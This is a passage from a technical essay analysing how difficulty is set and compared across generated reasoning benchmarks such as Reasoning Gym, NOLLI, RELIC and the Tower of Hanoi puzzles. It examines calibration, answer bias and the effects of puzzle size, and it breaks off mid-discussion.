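Stojanovski and colleagues call this a "difficulty cliff" and conclude that the models' skills are shallow. But the steepest drop, in code, comes from only two generators. The difficulty setting goes from 1 to 2 in one and from −1 to 7 in the other. These numbers have no common unit, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

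### "Hard" means something different in each generator

The library's published settings show how uneven the step from easy to hard is.

| Puzzle | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number grid in a spiral | 2×2 to 10×10 | 25×25 to 50×50 |
| Rubik's cube | 3×3×3, 3 to 10 scrambling turns | 5×5×5, 25 to 50 scrambling turns |
| Truth-tellers and liars | 2 people | 3 people |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 30 to 50 empty cells | 30 to 50 empty cells |
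| 4×4 Sudoku | 8 to 12 empty cells | 6 to 10 empty cells |

In the spiral puzzle, the solver has to list at most 100 numbers at the easy setting and at least 625 at the hard one. A model that copied each number correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 90% of 10×10 grids, 54% of 25×25 grids and 8% of 50×50 grids. A fall from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom could therefore happen even if the model understood what a spiral is.

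The 9×9 Sudoku has the same settings for "easy" and "hard", so any difference between the two scores is due to chance. The "hard" 4×4 Sudokus have fewer empty cells than the "easy" ones, so they are probably easier.

The library also includes Hodel's RE-ARC generators. Their easy setting draws evenly from seven levels of his two difficulty scores, while the hard setting uses only the fourth level. If the levels run from easiest to hardest, three of the seven levels in the easy setting are harder than the one used in the hard setting.

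The ranking of generators at the hard settings and the drops in performance from easy to hard therefore depend partly on how much the designers changed each parameter. Even within the graph category, the shortest-path grids grow from at most 8×8 to as much as 50×50, while the family-tree puzzles grow only from 4–8 people to 5–9.

Comparing o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 is safer, because both models faced the same settings. On geometry, o3-mini's score fell by 33.1 points and DeepSeek-R1's by only 11.8. If each of the four geometry generators supplied enough puzzles, that difference is real.

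Later work on the library has not removed the problem. In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) translated 94 of the puzzle types into 13 languages and tested 13 open-weight models on 50 puzzles of each type, with eight attempts at each puzzle. They replaced the original easy and hard settings with two points from the designers' own sequence of settings for each generator. The standard test used the point a quarter of the way along the sequence, and the harder test used the point three quarters of the way along.

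This applies the same rule to every generator, but the setting three quarters of the way along one designer's sequence may not be as hard as the same point on another's. Average scores on the harder test were up to 31 points lower than at the library's original default settings. For comparison, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-1.7B, which differ about eightfold in size, were 26 points apart on the English version of the standard test. The main results are averages over all 94 types, so they do not update the 2025 ranking of individual generators.

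Some places in the 2025 ranking may also reflect faults in the library, since Dobler and colleagues corrected several of its question templates and answer checkers. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) checked several collections of generators, including their own, and found mismatches among the puzzle a program generates, the text the model sees, the stored answer and the scoring.

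In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of generator for training. They warn that the settings usually don't form a steadily rising scale of difficulty. Settings interact, and a combination that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so the researchers choose training puzzles by the model's measured success rate.

### Comparing whole curves

Testing each generator at many settings avoids having to pick one. For a given model and generator, the researcher plots the success rate *p* against a setting *s*, such as the length of a list. The result is often a falling S-shaped curve, which a simple formula can describe:

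logit *p*(*s*) = *c*(*s*₅₀ − *s*).

Here *s*₅₀ is the setting at which the model succeeds half the time, and *c* is the steepness of the curve. The formula resembles the Rasch model but uses the setting instead of a separate difficulty for each generator.

In an invented example, a model sorts lists and finds routes through mazes. Both tasks use the same scale, *s*, which is the length of the correct answer, counted in numbers for sorting and in moves for mazes. Sorting has *s*₅₀ = 40 and *c* = 0.2, and mazes have *s*₅₀ = 32 and *c* = 0.05.

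| Length of the answer (invented data) | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 65% |
| 40 | 50% | 40% |
| 60 | 2% | 20% |

Mazes are clearly harder than sorting at length 20, but sorting is harder at length 60. The curves cross at a length of about 43, so the ranking in a benchmark with one fixed length would depend on which length its designers chose. The model can handle longer answers in sorting than in mazes before its success rate drops to 50%, but it then fails more abruptly.

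A shallow curve suggests that the setting captures only part of the difficulty. Two mazes with 40-move solutions may have very different numbers of dead ends, and mixing such mazes flattens the curve. A shallow curve also makes the 50% point harder to locate. Near that point, *p* falls by *c*/4 for each extra unit of length, or 5 percentage points per number for sorting and 1.25 points per move for mazes. With 100 puzzles, the standard error of 5 points therefore corresponds to about one number for sorting but four moves for mazes.

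Two generators can be compared this way only if they share a setting. Answer length is a reasonable choice for lists and routes, but empty Sudoku cells can't be converted into turns of a Rubik's cube. Comparing two models on one generator is simpler, because both curves use the same unit. If one model has a 50% success rate on lists of 40 numbers and another has the same rate on lists of 80, the second can sort lists twice as long equally well.

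Some newer collections are better suited to drawing such curves. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), an earlier paper on Sileo and colleagues' collection, a single continuous number controls each generator, changing features such as proof depth or plan length. Where a feature must be a whole number, the program rounds up or down at random, so a value of 3.4 would produce mostly 3s and some 4s.

*ArgGYM* (2026) has 12 types of puzzle about arguments that other arguments can defeat, each with 15 levels, and reports results for 42 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Its fixed test has only eight puzzles per type at each level, which gives each success rate a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, so a curve for a single type would be very rough. The main results pool levels 1–5 and levels 11–15. The generators can make more puzzles for finer measurements.

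### Defining difficulty without testing a model

Other designers try to derive a puzzle's difficulty from its mathematics. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) sorts 44 types of problem by computational complexity, which is how quickly the work grows as problems get larger. Its hard tier contains only problems that the paper classifies as NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method for solving them that stays fast at every size.

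However, complexity describes how the required work grows with problem size, so a small problem from a difficult class can be easy, as a 4×4 Sudoku is. The hard tier also includes finding how to order a chain of matrix multiplications to use the fewest operations. This problem has a well-known efficient method, which the benchmark uses to check the answers.

Srivastava and colleagues also shrink problems until the expected answer fits within the model's output limit. This avoids failing a model for running out of space, but models with different limits may receive problems of different sizes under the same label.

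*ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) grades Sudokus and three similar puzzles by the solving techniques they require. A "naked pair" in Sudoku, for example, is two cells in the same row, column or block that can each hold only the same two digits, so no other cell in that row, column or block can contain either digit. Using this technique takes two steps, spotting the pair and crossing out its digits in those other cells. More advanced techniques combine more steps.

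Their generator removes a clue only if the puzzle still has a single solution and a solver limited to techniques of the chosen depth can still find it. This sets a maximum difficulty for the puzzle but no minimum. The Sudoku program in Puzzles also enforces a minimum by discarding grids that turn out too easy. A language model may solve the puzzle in some other way, so the grade may not predict its success.

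### NOLLI: tuning every generator to one model

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model's measured success instead. It has 15 types of puzzle. Ten are in both English and Korean and five are only in Korean, which makes 25 language versions. Each version has Easy, Medium and Hard tiers of 100 puzzles each.

The researchers adjusted the generator's settings for each tier until a reference model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored within 10 points of a target: 75% for Easy, 50% for Medium and 25% for Hard. Eight of the puzzle types are plain translations, so the researchers tuned the English version and copied its settings to the Korean one. Of the 75 tiers, 72 met their targets. In the other three, all copied Korean tiers, the model scored 2 to 7 points above the upper limit.

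Choi and colleagues then tested 15 other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 averaged 78.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73.6%. Three small models scored below 3%, and the researchers left them out of further analysis.

The remaining 12 models and 25 versions form 300 pairs. In 255 of them (85%), the score fell from Easy to Medium and again from Medium to Hard. If the tiers were equally hard, that order would appear by chance in at most one pair in six, or about 50 of the 300. The order of the tiers therefore carries over well from the reference model to others. However, this only shows that the order of difficulty is similar across models for settings within a generator, which is a much weaker result than showing that the same generators are hard for different models.

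Opus 4.8 is a clear exception. In the Kinship puzzles, the solver reads a conversation about a family photograph and works out the Korean word for one person's relationship to another. Opus scored 59% on Easy, 54% on Medium and 77% on Hard. The Hard puzzles have 112 irrelevant remarks instead of 15, but shorter chains of relationships. Perhaps the remarks distracted Opus less than they distracted Gemini 3 Flash, so Opus benefited from the shorter chains.

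Two further checks tested how stable the tiers are. First, the researchers generated 50 new puzzles for each of 24 tiers and gave them to Gemini 3 Flash again. Twenty tiers stayed within their target range, and the other four missed it by at most 7 points. With only 50 puzzles per tier, chance would push about three of the 24 out of range even if every true success rate were exactly on target, so the settings seem to reproduce the intended difficulty about as well as this check could show.

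Second, they repeated the tuning for four versions with two other reference models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In seven of the eight sets of puzzles, all three models scored highest on Easy and lowest on Hard. The exception was a Korean code-breaking puzzle, on which Qwen scored 11%, 18% and 0% from Easy to Hard.

Qwen had solved none of the original puzzles of that type. To raise its scores to the targets, the researchers mixed in puzzles that require only reversing a string of text, which Qwen nearly always solved. These made up 80% of the Easy tier, 54% of the Medium tier and 27% of the Hard tier, and Qwen scored 75%, 53% and 25% on the three tiers. A score near 50% can therefore mean either that a model is unreliable on every puzzle, or that half the puzzles are trivial for it and the rest impossible.

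### Larger puzzles are not always harder

Because Choi and colleagues tuned for accuracy, they could check afterwards whether the harder tiers had larger puzzles. In eight of the 15 puzzle types, the most obvious measure of size grew from Easy to Hard. In five, it stayed fixed or changed without a steady rise, and in two it shrank.

- Sudoku stays at 9×9, but the number of given digits drops from 41 to 33.
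- In Yacht Dice, the solver assigns 12 rolls of the dice to scoring categories. There are always 12 rolls, but in the Hard tier, taking the best score for each roll as it comes leads much further from the best total.
- In the English code-breaking puzzle, Cipher, the hidden text shrinks from 20–24 letters to 6–10, while the number of layers of encryption rises from one to two. Gemini 3 Flash's score falls from 75% to 23%.

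Ranking generators by size would therefore be unreliable. But the result does not show that size is unimportant, because the researchers changed several settings at once. In Cipher, the second layer probably added more difficulty than the shorter text removed. To isolate the effect of size, they would have to vary the text length and keep the number of layers fixed.

The count of seven exceptions also depends on the choice of measure. Kinship counts as shrinking because its chains of relationships get shorter, but the conversation the model has to read gets much longer. A Sudoku with 33 given digits has 48 cells to fill, compared with 40 in the Easy tier. If we measured Kinship by the number of words in its prompt and Sudoku by its number of empty cells, both would count as growing.

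### What calibration removes

This method erases the reference model's own difficulty profile. Because the researchers set every Medium tier so that Gemini 3 Flash scores about 50%, its results can no longer show whether Sudoku is harder than code-breaking. The average scores of other models cannot show this directly either. Only the differences between another model's profile and the reference model's flat one are informative.

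The Korean versions of Cipher and Cryptarithmetic both use jamo, the letters that Korean writing combines into syllable blocks. Each block has an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. In Cipher, the solver has to split the blocks into jamo, undo the code and reassemble the blocks. In Cryptarithmetic, the solver has to work out which digit each jamo stands for in an addition.

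DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% of the English Cipher puzzles but only 5.7% of the Korean ones, a gap of 68.7 points before rounding. Korean text in general does not explain the gap, since the model scored only 5 points lower in Korean than in English on the eight translated types. The use of jamo as symbols does not explain it either, since the model did slightly better on Cryptarithmetic in Korean (56.0%) than in English (52.7%), although three other models lost about 33 points on the Korean version.

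To find the difficult step, Choi and colleagues tested parts of a related puzzle separately. When the jamo were already split and the solver only had to shift them along the alphabet, the 12 models averaged 97.9%. The average fell to 26.7% when the splitting step was added, and to 28.2% when the reassembly step was added instead. Converting between blocks and letters therefore accounts for most of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 can now largely do this conversion, scoring 93.7% on the Korean Cipher and 95.3% on the English one.

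However, the 68.7-point gap depends on the reference model, because the researchers tuned the English and Korean versions separately. It is therefore not a general measure of how much harder the Korean Cipher is, as the results after retuning show. The table gives success rates at the Medium setting.

| Model used for tuning | Model tested | English Cipher | Korean Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 50% |
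| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 95% |

With puzzles tuned on Gemini, the Korean Cipher looks nearly impossible for DeepSeek. With puzzles tuned on DeepSeek, the Korean version is easy for Gemini and the English one is very hard. In both cases, subtracting the Korean score from the English score gives a higher result for DeepSeek than for Gemini, by 85 points in the first pair of rows and 79 in the second. Both sets of puzzles suggest that the Korean Cipher is *relatively* harder for DeepSeek than for Gemini, but neither can establish whether the Korean or English version is harder in itself.

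Calibration can also create agreement between models that have little in common. In the notation of the Rasch model with interactions, tuning every generator until a reference model *r* scores 50% means choosing settings for which *b*_*g* = θ_*r* + γ_*rg*. Another model *m* then has

logit *p*(*m*, *g*) = θ_*m* − θ_*r* + γ_*mg* − γ_*rg*.

The last term is the same for every model that takes the test. If Gemini 3 Flash is unusually weak at Sudoku, tuning compensates by making the Sudokus easier, and all the other models will seem good at Sudoku. Even if the models' individual strengths and weaknesses were independent and equally variable, their profiles on the calibrated puzzles, measured in logits, would have an expected correlation of 0.5. Tuning to the average logit of four reference models instead of one would reduce this to 0.2.

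On the Medium tiers, the reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 52% of the English Sudokus and 44% of the Minesweeper boards, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all solved about 95% or more of both. But on Yacht Dice and Causal DAG, a puzzle about events that trigger one another, all three stayed close to 60%, barely above Gemini 3 Flash. The same puzzles remain hard for all three companies' models, but some of that overlap may come from the weaknesses of Gemini 3 Flash.

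The models also rank in an unexpected order on Causal DAG, where the solver has to work out how many events have happened by a given moment. GPT-5.5 solved about 61% of the Medium puzzles, while Llama 4 Maverick, which averaged only 14.4% across the benchmark, solved about 71%, and Qwen3.5-397B solved about 97%. A weak model may be unusually good at one task, but when it beats a much stronger one, the answer key and wording are worth checking, because the stronger model may be following a different and equally reasonable reading of the rules.

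## RELIC: generated grammars whose difficulty can be predicted from theory

The puzzle types in Reasoning Gym and NOLLI have no common unit of difficulty, but formal grammars come closer to having one. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates random grammars and tests whether language models can tell if a grammar can produce a given string of symbols. Computer scientists know how the computation this problem requires grows with the number of rules and the length of the string. A parser, a standard program for finding the structure of a string, determines every correct answer, so a strong model cannot lose points over an ambiguous question. The scores are for models from spring 2025.

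### A grammar small enough to work by hand

A grammar is a list of rules for replacing symbols. The process starts from the symbol S and continues until only small letters remain. This invented grammar has five rules:

```
S → A B
A → C A
A → a
B → b
C → c
```

The grammar can produce the string c c a b. The only rule for S gives A B, and B can only become b, so A has to produce c c a. Replacing A with C A gives the first c, replacing the new A with C A gives the second, and the last A becomes a.

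The string c a c b also ends in b, so A would have to produce c a c. Both rules for A end in either a or another A. Everything A produces therefore ends in a, so the grammar cannot generate c a c b.

Computer scientists call such a grammar context-free because a rule applies to a symbol regardless of what is next to it. RELIC uses only the two kinds of rule in this example. Nonlexical rules turn one symbol into two others, and lexical rules turn a symbol into a piece of the final string.

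A solver can justify a yes with one derivation, but to justify a no it must prove that no derivation exists. This proof is easy with five rules. It is harder with several hundred, because a symbol may have many possible replacements and the solver has to consider different places to divide the string.

A standard parser does this by working through every stretch of the string, from shortest to longest. It tries every way to cut each stretch in two and every rule that could join the two parts. A string of length ℓ has (ℓ³ − ℓ)/6 combinations of stretch and cut, which is 10 for a string of four symbols, 165 for ten and 20,825 for fifty. With *G* rules, the total work is proportional to *G*·ℓ³. Parsing a string of 50 symbols with a grammar of 500 nonlexical rules takes about 10 million checks.

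### How much reasoning the task should take

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a long calculation needs long written reasoning. Petty and colleagues combine the parser's running time with earlier theoretical results on transformers and conclude that a model can solve the task in principle, but the number of written steps must grow at least as fast as *G*·ℓ^1.7. The known upper limit is *G*·ℓ⁶. At the lower limit, doubling the number of rules doubles the number of steps, and doubling the length of the string multiplies it by 3.2.

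These limits apply to a method that works for every grammar and string, but some instances are much easier. If no rule can put the string's last symbol at the end, one line of reasoning is enough to reject it. But writing out the derivation of a valid string takes more steps as the string gets longer, and a string of 50 symbols takes 49 nonlexical and 50 lexical steps.

### Two hundred grammars and eight models

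The program chooses rules at random, then removes those that can never lead to a finished string or that S can never reach. Petty and colleagues made about 1,000 grammars and kept 200 in which the numbers of rules and symbols were as weakly correlated as possible, to separate their effects. A grammar could have up to about 500 rules of each kind.

For each grammar, RELIC includes up to ten valid and ten invalid strings at every length from 1 to 50, so each grammar is itself a generator with up to 1,000 instances. The valid strings come from applying the grammar's rules at random, and the invalid ones from drawing random symbols and discarding any string the grammar could produce. To save money, the researchers gave o3 and the three open models at most 200 strings per grammar, which still keeps the standard error of a grammar's success rate below about 4 percentage points.

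The table shows the five OpenAI models, including two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Accuracy weights valid and invalid strings equally, so guessing scores 50%. Macro F1 is a related score that drops sharply when a model gives nearly every string the same answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Leans towards | Correlation of macro F1 with log of nonlexical rules | String length with the longest reasoning |
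|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% | No | −0.75 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | Yes | −0.57 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 59.2% | No | −0.79 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1% | Yes | −0.10 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% | No | −0.59 | 8 |

The three open models (two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) scored between 47% and 49%, no better than guessing.

Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of nonlexical rules. For o3, a tenfold increase in rules lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so going from 50 rules to 100 lowered it about as much as going from 200 to 400. Near 500 rules, every model was at or below chance. Longer strings also lowered accuracy, with the steepest drop between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

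The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect well. However, it predicts the amount of work rather than accuracy, and nobody derived the logarithmic fall in accuracy from it. Grammar size also leaves much of the variation between grammars unexplained. The number of nonlexical rules accounts for 56% of the variation in o3's macro F1, but only 16% of the variation in its accuracy.

### Longer strings, shorter reasoning

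As the strings got longer, the models' reasoning peaked early, at about a tenth of the available tokens, and then shrank. Even o3 wrote the most for strings of 12 symbols. If the models had parsed the strings, their reasoning would have kept growing with length.

To find out what had changed, Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to separate full derivations or proofs from guesses based on surface features in the visible reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. In a trial with 62 responses, GPT-5 agreed with the majority human judgment 83% of the time. Derivations were most common for very short strings, and guessing replaced them at about the string length where the reasoning began to get shorter.

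Some individual responses are odd. The small DeepSeek model counted 41 symbols in a valid string of 46, then rejected the string after considering only one of the ways to continue it. In another case, it correctly rejected an invalid string, but its reason was that the string lacked the symbol t27, which does not occur in that grammar.

OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini and reveals only its length. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switch to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting", because their reasoning gets shorter as the strings get longer. The inference is plausible, since a written derivation of a valid string cannot get shorter as the string grows. But the averages combine valid and invalid strings, and a model can sometimes correctly reject a random string in a line or two. Separate averages for valid strings would be better evidence. The program can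 make invalid strings by slightly editing valid ones, which should remove many of these quick rejections. However, the published results use only random strings.

Petty and colleagues also trained the two Gemma models on strings from 100 of the grammars and found no significant improvement. They take this as a sign that the models already understood the task but could not do it. But the training examples gave only the correct yes or no answer, without a derivation. This trained the models to answer in one step, which the theory suggests cannot work for grammars in general, so the lack of improvement is not very informative.

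Reasoning models do not generally show this shrinking effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared right and wrong answers on CogniLoad, another set of generated puzzles. Across 25 models, wrong answers were on average 23% longer than right ones, and o3's were 67% longer, so o3 does not always stop reasoning early. This is compatible with the RELIC finding, which compares short strings with long ones rather than right answers with wrong ones.

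Some newer models do write less on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) examined failed attempts at mathematics problems at four difficulty levels. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average length fell from 101,700 tokens to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.6 showed no such decline, and its average over all attempts, successful or not, rose slightly from 59,200 to 64,100.

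### Agreement among grammars of similar size

Large grammars are harder for nearly every model, so size alone could give two models similar difficulty rankings for the 200 grammars. Petty and colleagues therefore divided the grammars into five groups, with 1–100 nonlexical rules, 101–200 and so on, and calculated Spearman correlations between models within each group. They did the same for individual strings, with each group covering ten lengths.

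Within these groups, the same grammars and strings tended to be hard for most models. Petty and colleagues present the correlations as colour charts without numbers, so the strength of this pattern is uncertain. If the grammars are spread evenly across the groups, each group has about 40, and a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.70.

The grouping controls for size much better among large grammars than among small ones. Because accuracy falls with the logarithm of size, the effect of size within a group depends on the ratio between its largest and smallest grammars. At 25 points for each tenfold increase, size could still lower o3's accuracy by up to 50 points within the first group, but by only about 7 in the second and 2 in the last. Agreement in the first group may therefore come mostly from size. In the higher groups it must have another source, and the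 correlations were stronger for grammars with 201–300 rules than for those with 101–200.

One possible source is the number of different symbols in the rules. This number still varies within a group, and for o4-mini its logarithm correlates with macro F1 at −0.60.

The exceptions were GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, whose rankings resembled each other but not those of the other six models. Petty and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards answering yes. Both models answered yes more often as strings got longer, and to nearly every string of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 answered no to most strings regardless of length. According to an earlier version of the paper, *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025), all eight models agreed moderately on strings of up to ten symbols, and the two small ones diverged on longer strings. That fits the explanation, because the models turn to guessing on longer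 strings, and their guesses depend heavily on any bias towards one answer.

### How answer bias imitates a difficulty profile

A model's score on RELIC depends partly on how often the answer it favors is correct, as with the yes-or-no navigation questions in BIG-Bench Hard. Two models that favor opposite answers will therefore have difficulty with different strings, even if they are equally good at telling valid strings from invalid ones.

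The same can happen with whole grammars if some have a larger share of valid strings than others. In RELIC they do, because not every grammar can produce ten valid strings of every length. Petty and colleagues give valid and invalid strings equal weight in their accuracy figures, but don't state whether they did so in the rankings. This invented example shows the effect without equal weighting.

| Invented data | Model that leans towards yes | Model that leans towards no |
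|---|---|---|
| Answers yes to valid strings | 84% | 50% |
| Answers yes to invalid strings | 50% | 16% |
| Accuracy on Grammar P (80% valid strings) | 77% | 57% |
| Accuracy on Grammar Q (20% valid strings) | 57% | 77% |

Each model answers yes at the same rates in both grammars, so neither grammar is harder for either model, even though Grammar Q appears harder for the first model and Grammar P for the second.

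Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for yes-or-no judgments, separates the two influences. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it to study when models refuse requests. If *H* is the share of valid strings that receive a yes and *F* is the share of invalid strings that do, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

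The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well a model distinguishes valid strings from invalid ones. The criterion, *c*, measures its bias toward answering yes or no, with positive values indicating a bias toward no. Both invented models have a *d*′ of 1, but their criteria are −0.5 and 0.5.

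The formula for *d*′ assumes that a model's evidence varies equally for both kinds of string. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal variation in every model it tested, so the correction is only approximate.

Bias can also make models falsely appear to agree on which grammars are hard. Two models that tend to answer no will both score well on grammars with many invalid strings, even if neither can parse anything. This weakens RELIC's main finding on shared difficulty, because the reported agreement became stronger as grammars got larger and accuracy approached chance. When models cannot tell valid strings from invalid ones, their scores no longer reflect which grammars are harder, but the scores can still agree because the models share a preference for no. This probably explains some of the agreement among the other six models. Correlating *d*′ between models across grammars would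 show how much agreement remains once bias is removed.

A model's leaning toward yes or no also seems to be a fairly stable trait. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether to act, for instance by using a tool. Of the 21 models whose leaning it could measure well, 18 answered yes less often than the stated rule warranted. Across 27 models, the leaning on one type of question correlated at 0.88 with the leaning on others. A model could therefore show the same apparent weakness on every yes-or-no generator in a benchmark.

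Reversing the question so that "no" takes the place of "yes" is a useful check. In the same study, it showed that 4 of 16 models mainly preferred one answer word. In 2025, Petty and colleagues suggested an extension that asks for the derivation itself, which would avoid the problem because a model cannot produce a derivation by leaning towards "yes".

### Newer tests with grammars

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether theory also predicts difficulty across different classes of formal language. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks these classes by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them, and context-free languages are on its second level. Across 115 tasks, performance fell as the level rose. More computation kept improving performance, without a hard ceiling, but reliable answers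 would have required an impractical amount. This matches the theory behind RELIC, in which a model can solve the problem but needs a great deal of written reasoning.

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave models a grammar with paired rules for two invented languages and a sentence to translate from one to the other. Only an exact translation counted, so a preference for answering yes or no could not affect the scores. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand words needed to model a human language, and dropped noticeably for sentences longer than 20 words.

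GPT-5's scores do not show how it would do on RELIC. The larger translation grammars consist mostly of dictionary entries and have sentence structure similar to that of natural languages, while RELIC's rules are random.

In the translation test, difficulty also depended on the target language's alphabet, even when the structure of the grammar stayed the same. The theory does not account for this, since a formula based on the number of rules and symbols would predict the same difficulty for every alphabet. The models did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. When the Hebrew words included vowel marks, the models translated no sentence correctly at any length or grammar size. Changing the order of subject, verb and object in the target language made no significant difference.

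## Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and the dispute over puzzle size

A planning puzzle asks for a sequence of moves from a starting position to a goal. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of moves in the shortest solution, though easy to count, is a poor guide to which of two different puzzles is harder for a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out about a hundred correct moves in one puzzle but went wrong after about four in another. The Apple researchers concluded that reasoning models have a basic limit, and critics replied that faults in the puzzles had produced much of the result.

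### Four puzzles with one size setting each

The size of each puzzle depends on a single number, *N*:

- In Tower of Hanoi, *N* disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^*N* − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers stand in a line with one gap between the colours. They swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, and can't move backwards. This takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves.
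- In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for two or three pairs, and three people for more pairs.
- In Blocks World, the solver restacks *N* blocks in a given order, moving one top block at a time. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to *N*.

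The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and a few other models, including o3-mini. A simulator checked each list of moves and rejected the whole answer if any move broke a rule. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

Each size had only one puzzle, such as the standard eight-disk tower, and each model attempted it 25 times. The standard error of up to 10 percentage points therefore doesn't account for any differences between puzzles of the same size.

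Every model's success rate fell to about zero as the puzzles grew. Reasoning only delayed the fall, and near the point of failure the models' reasoning became shorter, as also happened on RELIC's long strings. On Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts and the nine-disk puzzle in none.

The fall to zero could happen without any sudden change in how the model works. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If a model makes errors at a constant rate per move, doubling the moves squares its success rate, so 18.2% would drop to 3.3%. At that rate, 25 attempts would produce less than one success on average.

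However, a constant error rate per move cannot explain the difference between the puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. A model that gets through 31 moves 95% of the time should get through 11 equally easy moves 98% of the time. The moves in River Crossing must therefore have been much harder for Claude. R1 and o3-mini showed the same contrast.

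### Moves, branching, search depth and answer length

Measures of a planning puzzle's size include the number of moves, branching (the number of legal options at each step), and search depth (how many moves ahead a solver has to look to tell a good option from a bad one). The length of the written answer matters separately, because a language model has to produce every move as text.

Hanoi has many moves but needs no search, because a simple rule solves it. On every other move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg, always in the same direction. In between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is. (The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even.)

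River Crossing requires more foresight. In the 11-move solution for three pairs, four of the six people are across after five crossings, and the sixth crossing has to bring two of them back. A solver that always tried to increase the number of people on the far bank would get stuck at that point.

Lawsen (2025) makes this distinction between the length of a solution and the difficulty of finding it in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a critical comment on the Apple study. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, and the table below applies that figure to both puzzles. The number of positions for River Crossing is an upper limit because it includes positions that break the safety rule.

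| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Legal first moves | Search depth | Positions | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | 2 | 1 with the rule | 243 | 310 tokens |
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 2 | 1 with the rule | 6,561 | 2,550 tokens |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | 2 | 1 with the rule | 59,049 | 10,230 tokens |
| River Crossing, 2 pairs, boat for 2 | 5 | 6 | up to 5 | 32 | 50 tokens |
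| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 | 9 | up to 11 | 128 | 110 tokens |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs, boat for 3 | 11 | 30 | up to 11 | 2,048 | 110 tokens |

Three-pair River Crossing has more branching and a greater search depth than five-disk Hanoi, but fewer positions, so a program that tried every possibility would finish it sooner. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point, and suggest that the models' training data contained few River Crossing puzzles of this size.

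They did not test that explanation. The puzzle has the same rules as an older one about jealous husbands, which traditionally uses three pairs, so solutions for that size are not rare, although the version with actors and agents may be. Another possible cause is that Claude had trouble applying the safety rule, even before any long search began. In one of the reasoning traces they print, for a puzzle with two pairs, Claude moved both actors across, leaving both agents behind, and then mistook this safe position for a violation.

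### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

Lawsen, who wrote the comment largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised three main objections. The first was that long Hanoi solutions might not fit within a model's output limit. At 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before reaching nine. Lawsen therefore argued that models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

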